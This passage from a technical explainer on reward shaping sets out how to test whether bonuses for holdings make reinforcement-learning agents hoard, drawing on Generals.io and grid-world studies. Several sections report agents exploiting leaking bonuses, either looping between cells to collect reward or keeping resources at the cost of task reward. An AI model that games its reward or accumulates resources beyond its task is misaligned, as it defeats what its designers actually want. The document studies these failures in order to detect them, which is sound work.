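The most direct test is to compute the optimal policies with and without the bonus. This is possible if the experimenter can reduce the economy to a manageable number of states, for example by limiting the number of goods and prices. Value iteration starts with V(s) = 0 everywhere and repeatedly replaces each V(s) with the largest E[r + γV(s′)] over the available actions. When the values settle, the experimenter lists the best actions in each state for R and for R + F. To find the critical coefficient, the experimenter raises the weight c until the lists differ.

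The experimenter can search quickly by trying a high and a low weight and repeatedly halving the interval between them. This works because any policy's return is its base return plus the weight c times its bonus, which is linear in c. A policy that is optimal both without the bonus and at some weight is therefore optimal at every weight in between.

Solving the base task once can also be enough. For each action, the experimenter calculates how much base reward the agent loses by taking it once before returning to the optimal policy, and how much bonus the agent gains per unit of c. The critical coefficient is the smallest ratio of loss to gain among the actions that gain bonus. Keeping the eight coins for a step loses 1 in base reward and gains 8 per unit of c under the level bonus or 0.8 under the change bonus, so the ratios are 0.125 and 1.25.

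This shortcut has to cover every state the agent could reach, including states the optimal policy avoids. If the agent can work without limit, the smallest ratio under a level bonus is zero, because for any positive c, an agent with enough coins gets a higher return by keeping them. An experimenter interested only in agents that start with 8 coins should compare returns from that state, which gives a coefficient of about 0.056.

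If two policies are equally good under the base reward, a tiny bonus can make one of them better, so the set of optimal policies changes without any loss of base reward. Recording the base return of the new optimal policy at each weight shows whether the change lost any base reward.

### What a smaller economy leaves out

Limiting holdings keeps the number of states manageable but can make a bonus look safer than it is. The table shows the critical coefficient of a level bonus for an agent that starts with 8 coins and can work to earn one more per step, up to a maximum.

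| Maximum coins in the model | Bonus from hoarding forever | Critical coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 80c | 0.125 |
| 10 | 99c | 0.101 |
| 20 | 152c | 0.066 |
| 40 | 177c | 0.057 |
| No limit | 180c | 0.056 |

The experimenter can raise the limit until the coefficient stops changing, but an action missing from the model is harder to detect. For example, a model without trade would not include the trading loop that a one-sided bonus rewards.

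Removing chance from an environment can also hide a difference between rewards. Gleave and colleagues compare two rewards that have the same optimal policy on a small grid if every move succeeds. If the agent may slip, the optimal policy for one of them is to take a penalty of 1 to stay away from a cliff with a penalty of 4. In the eight-coin environment, if the project fails half the time but always uses up the coins, it is worth only 5 on average, and the critical coefficient of a level bonus falls from 0.125 to 0.0625.

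Grouping similar states can produce false alarms instead. Suppose the model treats all holdings from 5 to 8 coins as one state. With Φ = c × coins, the bonus for working is 0.4c when it earns the sixth coin and 0.2c when it earns the eighth, so the same action in the same group has two different bonuses. The linear test then finds no potential, even though the bonus has one in the full economy. The experimenter should test the formula on exact holdings and use groups only to find optimal policies.

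In an economy with several learners, the coefficient at which a bonus changes an agent's best choice also depends on how the others behave. In the joint-project game, each agent earns 10 if both spend and 4 if it keeps its coins. If its partner spends, a level bonus with coefficient c makes keeping better when 4 + 8c exceeds 10, or c exceeds 0.75. Keeping is already the best reply to a partner that keeps its coins, even without a bonus.

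## Testing a bonus by training agents

A calculation can find the best policy under a bonus, but training produces policies that are rarely optimal. Training results can therefore be misleading. A bonus with a holdings leak may leave an agent's behaviour unchanged, and a potential-based bonus may change it.

In the eight-coin environment, a level bonus of c = 0.25, twice the critical coefficient, makes hoarding better than spending. Suppose a Q-learning agent starts with estimates of zero, uses a learning rate of 0.5 and always takes the action with the higher estimate. If it tries "Spend" first, that estimate rises to 5, so the agent spends its coins in every later episode. It never discovers that hoarding is better, and an experimenter watching it would think the bonus was safe.

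*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) notes that a bad potential can slow learning by any amount, so training results can be misleading for a safe bonus too.

PPO and similar methods train a second network, the critic, to estimate the value of each state, and the agent repeats actions that turn out better than estimated. Under a potential-based bonus, the correct estimate for each state is lower by Φ(s). Khabibullaev and Dandekar point out that the bonus cancels out of these comparisons once the critic's estimates have fallen by that amount.

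Until the critic's estimates are accurate, the bonus can push the agent toward the wrong action. Let Φ = 5 × coins and suppose the critic starts with an estimate of zero everywhere. Over one step, spending the eight coins gives 10 − 40 = −30 and keeping them gives 36 − 40 = −4, so the agent learns to keep them. The correct estimate for holding eight coins is 10 − 40 = −30. Once the critic reaches it, spending gives −30 + 30 = 0 relative to the estimate and keeping gives −4 + 0.9 × (−30) + 30 = −1, so spending is better by 1 again.

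### Material advantage in Generals.io

The best evidence on how a potential based on holdings affects learning comes from Generals.io, an online strategy game played on a grid. In the two-player version, a player wins by capturing the opponent's general. Players use army units both to fight and as a resource they spend to capture castles. The general and each captured castle produce one unit every two turns, and each cell of ordinary land produces one every 50 turns. Capturing a neutral castle takes 40 to 50 units, so the castle needs 80 to 100 turns to replace them.

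Straka and Schmid (2025), in *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, first trained an agent to imitate strong human players and then improved it by self-play, in which it played against earlier versions of itself. The base reward was 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. They added a potential-based bonus with

Φ = 0.3 × land + 0.3 × army + 0.4 × castles,

where each term is the logarithm of the agent's amount divided by the enemy's, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. The potential therefore measures relative wealth, and it doesn't change if both players grow at the same rate.

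The agent trained with the bonus won 71.9 per cent of its games against one trained by self-play without it. The agent without the bonus spent most of its time gathering an army and attacking, which experienced players could fend off, while the agent with the bonus built up a material advantage and avoided unnecessary risks.

This change in style could be a holdings leak or an effect on learning. The formula for the bonus is correct, but Straka and Schmid say only that γ is between 0 and 1 and do not state the potential of the final state. The bonus is safe if that potential is zero, but otherwise the agent has a reason to finish with more than it needs.

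Suppose an agent can attack now and win with probability 0.9, or build up first and win with probability 0.8. Without discounting, the base reward gives 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for attacking and 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 for building up. Suppose also that attacking now leaves the two sides level, with a potential of 0, while building up leaves a potential of 0.6 after a win and −0.6 after a loss. If the agent keeps this potential at the end, building up is worth 0.8 × 1.6 − 0.2 × 1.6 = 0.96, which is more than the 0.8 for attacking.

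The win rate is also less certain than its margin of 2.1 percentage points suggests. Straka and Schmid base that margin on 2,000 games between two particular agents, so it covers only luck in those games. Another pair of training runs might have produced a different result.

### Superhuman play without the bonus

Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a stronger agent using only wins and losses as the reward, with γ = 1 and no human games. To give the agent early wins to learn from without adding anything to the reward, they started the two generals 2 to 6 cells apart and widened the distance in stages to between 17 and 28 cells.

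The agent trained for seven days on four GPUs. It then played on the public ladder for two months and ranked first in all ten weekly standings that overlapped that period. It won 189 of 256 games against the player the community considers the best ever, and 22 of 23 against the 2025 agent.

A player can't capture a defended general without an army, so this agent must have learned to accumulate units for their instrumental value alone. Its success also suggests that the earlier unshaped agent played recklessly because of how it was trained, not because reckless play is optimal under the win-loss reward. But the two projects used different networks, training methods and amounts of computing, so the comparison doesn't identify the cause.

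Straka and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison. They trained eight smaller agents, four with the win-loss reward and four with a potential-based bonus added, using the same four random seeds for each reward. The potential was

0.3 × log(army ratio) ÷ log 1.6 + 0.3 × log(land ratio) ÷ log 1.3,

with each logarithm, after division, limited to between −1 and 1. An army lead beyond 1.6 to 1 or a land lead beyond 1.3 to 1 therefore adds nothing. There was no discounting, so the bonus was simply Φ(s′) − Φ(s), and the terminal potential was zero.

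Under this potential, buying a castle is like spending the eight coins. If both players have 200 units and one spends 45 on a castle, the army term falls from 0 to about −0.16. The player gets this back as the castle produces units, or at the latest when the game ends.

| Training time | Mean lead with the bonus | Direct games won with the bonus | Lead in each pair of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 149 Elo | 75% | positive in all four |
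| 48 hours | 93 Elo | 65% | +219, +152, +2, −1 |

Elo is a rating scale on which a lead of 150 points corresponds to an expected score of about 70 per cent. The agents with the bonus were behind on average for the first 1,500 of the about 5,000 training iterations in the first 24 hours.

### What the narrowing gap shows

The theorem gives a reason to expect the gap to close. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, all Nash equilibria have the same expected result. The bonus leaves the equilibria unchanged, so if both kinds of agent learned equilibrium strategies, neither would beat the other on average.

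But four pairs of runs are too few to show that the gap is closing. The mean lead of 93 has a standard error of about 55, because two pairs are level and two are still far apart. Straka and colleagues only hypothesise that more training would narrow the gap further. Their final agent trained on roughly ten times as many frames, but they trained no agent with the bonus on that many.

A closed Elo gap wouldn't rule out a leak either, because Elo, like OpenAI Five's win rate, doesn't measure surplus holdings. In this comparison, the evidence that the bonus is safe comes from its formula and terminal potential.

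That evidence has one gap, which is that Straka and colleagues do not state the potential at the 2,048-turn limit, where games stop with a reward of zero for both players. If the learner treats the limit as the end of the game but the potential is not zero there, a player with the largest possible lead keeps a bonus of 0.6 in a draw. Suppose that player can either play safely for the draw or make an attack that decides the game. Under the base reward, the attack is worthwhile if it succeeds more than half the time, but with the leftover potential it must succeed more than 80 per cent of the time. Games may rarely reach the limit, since the final agent's self-play games averaged about 730 turns.

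### One optimum and several learning outcomes

Khabibullaev and Dandekar used many more runs in their grid experiments, which compared the same information in safe and leaking forms. They fixed their comparisons and tests in advance and trained ten agents in each condition for three million steps. Each agent had to reach a goal through a single opening in a wall or a line of lava, and could see only a small area around itself. One potential used the straight-line distance to the goal, and another used the length of the shortest path around obstacles. A one-sided bonus rewarded decreases in straight-line distance.

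The table gives the success rate averaged over training, with the number of runs out of ten that never learned the task in brackets.

| Bonus | Lava, 7-by-7 view | Wall, 7-by-7 view | Wall, 5-by-5 view |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 (1) | 0.89 (0) | 0.94 (0) |
| Potential, straight line | 0.45 (3) | 0.90 (0) | 0.82 (0) |
| Potential, shortest path | 0.84 (0) | 0.88 (0) | 0.65 (3) |
| One-sided, straight line | 0.00 (10) | 0.00 (10) | not tested |

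The first three rewards have the same optimal policies, apart from a small remainder at the time limit. But the shortest-path potential was the most helpful in the lava task and the least reliable in the wall task with the smaller view. A difference between agents trained with and without a bonus therefore does not by itself show that the bonus changed the optimal policy.

The one-sided bonus used the same distances as the straight-line potential, so the difference between them comes from the form of the bonus. With the one-sided bonus, moving back and forth between two cells forever gives a discounted return of about 2.0, similar to the return from reaching the goal. None of the 20 agents trained with this bonus learned either task, and almost all of their test episodes contained a loop. This is the clearest evidence in these studies that a leaking bonus can ruin training when its potential-based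 version does not, although the bonus was based on distance rather than holdings.

### Where the wealth scale starts

Even adding a constant to a potential can change what an agent learns. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, consider the first time a Q-learning agent tries an action. If every estimate starts at Q₀, the first result raises the action's estimate only if the reward, including the bonus, is greater than (1 − γ)Q₀. The agent tends to repeat the action if the estimate rises and to try something else if it falls.

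The designer can use this to decide which actions the agent repeats early on. Adding b/(γ − 1) to the potential of every state except the final one adds b to the reward for every step except the last. If the base reward for an ordinary step is r, setting b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r cancels the effects of both r and the starting estimates Q₀.

Müller and Kudenko tested this on a grid with γ = 0.95 and starting estimates of −1, 0 and 1. When the only base reward was for reaching the goal, agents learned the optimal policy within 250,000 steps only with the matching value of b. When every step had a reward of −1, some agents with the matching value learned very quickly and others did not learn at all. With starting estimates of zero, this value lowers the potential by 20, so ending an episode anywhere earns a bonus of about 20. The potential was also zero when time ran out, and some agents kept returning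 to a cell where an earlier episode had stopped.

The constant b also mattered with neural networks. In a task where a car must build up speed to climb a hill, only two of the values tested, b = 0 and b = 1, reliably produced agents that could solve it. In a pole-balancing task, every positive value ruined performance.

The same choice affects a wealth potential. With γ = 0.9 and Φ = c × coins, an agent that idles with 100 coins receives 90c − 100c = −10c. With Φ = c × (coins − 200), it receives −90c + 100c = 10c for the same action. If the agent's estimates start at zero, under the first potential it will idle once and then try something else, while under the second it will keep idling until exploration leads it to a better action.

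### Four training arms

The theory suggests an experiment to distinguish a bonus's effect on optimal behaviour from its effect on learning. The experimenter trains four groups of agents that differ only in their reward. The last column of the table shows the optimal behaviour in the eight-coin environment when the bonus under test is a level bonus with c = 0.25.

| Arm | Reward during training | Optimal behaviour |
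|---|---|---|
| Base | Base reward only | Spend at once |
| Bonus | Base reward plus the bonus under test | Keep forever |
| Potential | Base reward plus a potential-based bonus for the same holdings, with zero terminal potential | Spend at once |
| Withdrawal | Same as the bonus arm until halfway, then base reward only | Keep at first, then spend at once |

The full design is an inference from the theory, but researchers have run parts of it. Straka and colleagues ran the base and potential arms and scored them by Elo. Khabibullaev and Dandekar ran the base, bonus and potential arms, using distance instead of holdings.

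The difference between the base and bonus arms is the total effect of the bonus, which may include both a change in the optimal policies and a change in learning speed. The base and potential arms have the same optimal policies, so any difference between them must come from learning.

Comparing the bonus and potential arms comes closest to isolating the leak, because both direct the agent towards the same holdings. The match is best for a change bonus, whose potential-based version with γ = 0.99 differs by only 0.01c per coin held on each step, apart from the final deduction. A level bonus has no close match, because it rewards the agent for standing still with its coins, while a wealth potential penalizes it for doing so. The experimenter should therefore run the potential arm with several weights and constants, to check that the result doesn't depend on one particular choice.

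The withdrawal arm tests whether hoarding continues after the bonus stops. Several training methods, including PIES, already reduce a bonus over time. *AtomicRL* (2026), a method for robot manipulation, gradually lowers the weight of its dense rewards because permanent ones may "dilute the terminal success signal" and favour local gains. *CooT* (2025) describes shrinking the bonus in the cooperative cooking game Overcooked until only the game's reward is left, and includes agents that never had a bonus for comparison. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) compares dense, intermediate and sparse rewards with a schedule that moves from dense to sparse, keeping the data, base models and training settings the same. A test for a leak needs the same controls and a record of what the agents hold.

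As with PIES, training must continue long enough after the bonus ends. Suppose an agent trained with a level bonus has learned that keeping its eight coins is worth 20, twice the value of spending them. Each time it keeps the coins without a bonus, Q-learning multiplies the estimate by 1 − α(1 − γ). With α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the estimate falls below 10 after 14 updates. With α = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, that takes about 6,900 updates, so an agent that is still hoarding after 5,000 may not have had time to unlearn the bonus.

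The combination of arms that end up hoarding narrows down the explanation.

| Arms in which agents hoard | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Bonus only | Holdings leak |
| Bonus and potential | Attention to holdings early in training |
| Bonus and withdrawal | Habit that outlasted the bonus, or a different equilibrium |
| All four | The base reward or the learning method |

If agents don't hoard in any arm, the bonus may be harmless, or the agents may not have trained long enough to exploit it. Training other agents with a bonus known to cause hoarding would show whether the experiment can detect hoarding. Bahrpeyma similarly recommends testing deliberately bad shaping signals, and comparing the shaped return with the task reward throughout training.

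### Scoring base reward and holdings

The experimenter should record two scores for each arm, the holdings and the base return, which excludes the bonus. Both scores are needed to detect a leak.

One solution is to compare agents with equal base returns, even if one needed more training to get there. Straka and colleagues rated 104 saved versions of their eight agents on a common scale. An experimenter could choose similarly rated versions from the two groups, then compare their armies and land at the same stage of a game. A consistent difference would show that the bonus changed how the agents win, which the ratings don't measure.

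An agent can also hold a lot of resources because it has not learned how to use them. In *Ecological Reinforcement Learning* (2020), an agent had to pick up an axe and use it to hunt a deer. After training with a one-time bonus for the first part of the task, it picked up the axe and then stood still for the rest of the 100-step test. Standing still earned no further bonus, so the agent was not being rewarded for keeping the axe and had probably failed to learn to hunt.

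The testing procedure also affects the scores. Khabibullaev and Dandekar used two procedures to test agents trained without a bonus on the lava task. When the agents chose actions at random according to their learned probabilities, they ran out of time in 22 per cent of episodes. When the same agents always took their most probable action, they ran out of time in 38 per cent, and in every one of those episodes they were stuck in a loop. In an economic task, an agent stuck in a loop with its money unspent could be mistaken for a hoarder.

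Both scores also vary between runs with the same reward. In another experiment, Straka and colleagues trained five agents on wins and losses with identical settings and different seeds. At about the same iteration, three had ratings between 1,918 and 1,971, while the other two were at 996 and 963. The two slow agents improved later, but an experimenter with only one run per reward could easily have mistaken this difference for an effect of the reward. If a bonus makes three runs in ten fail, as the shortest-path potential did in the wall task, a set of four runs will include no failures about 24 per cent of the time.

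### A choice on the last step

A more direct test is to offer the agent a trade on the last step of an episode, when its coins can't help it earn later rewards. An agent that follows the base reward should exchange all of its coins for a project of any positive value. If it refuses, it is giving up task reward to keep them. The experimenter can estimate how much it will give up by varying the project's value.

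The second half of the test reverses the exchange, so an agent with no coins can accept a loss of base reward to gain eight coins on the last step. The test needs this half because a one-sided bonus rewards gaining coins but not keeping them. The table gives the optimal choices under each training reward, with γ = 0.9.

| Training reward | Smallest project worth 8 coins | Largest loss worth accepting for 8 coins |
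|---|---|---|
| Base reward only | 0 | 0 |
| Potential-based, zero terminal potential | 0 | 0 |
| Potential-based, potential kept at the end | 7.2c | 7.2c |
| Level bonus | 8c | 8c |
| Change bonus | 8c | 8c |
| One-sided bonus | 0 | 8c |

The original project, worth 10, would be a poor choice for this test, because an agent that hoards under a level bonus with c = 0.25 should still buy it on the last step. The same agent should refuse a project worth 1. The test can also detect leaks too small to change the main decision. With c = 0.1, for example, the agent should refuse any last-step project worth less than 0.8.

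These predictions come from the theory, and the studies of Generals.io and the grid tasks did not include such a test. The test works only if the agent can observe how much time is left and has faced similar choices in training. Otherwise, it may refuse a cheap project because it has never seen one. The experimenter can check this by offering the same project for free. An agent that takes the free project but won't spend coins on it has shown that it recognises the project's value. Agents from the base arm should face the same choices, because the bonus can't be the cause if they refuse.

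The choice must also involve a loss of base reward. In Generals.io with γ = 1, a certain win is worth the same now as 100 turns later, so an agent that gathers more land before finishing the game loses no base reward. A test there would need positions where waiting lowers the chance of winning.

### Dispositions that the theorem does not cover

The theorem's main limit for research on acquisitiveness is that it compares returns and does not predict which dispositions a network will learn. Suppose two agents always work until they have eight coins and then buy the project. One may have learned to gather whatever the project requires, and the other to gather coins in general and buy the project when it is available. They get the same return in training, so neither the base reward nor a potential-based bonus distinguishes between them. In a new environment where coins buy nothing, the first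 may stop working and the second may keep collecting coins.

A safe bonus can still influence which disposition an agent develops, because it changes the experience the network learns from. The extra early deaths in Khabibullaev and Dandekar's lava task are one example of such a change. A wealth potential might give an agent much more early practice at earning than at spending. If agents from the base and potential arms then treated an unfamiliar resource differently, the theorem would neither have predicted the difference nor ruled it out.
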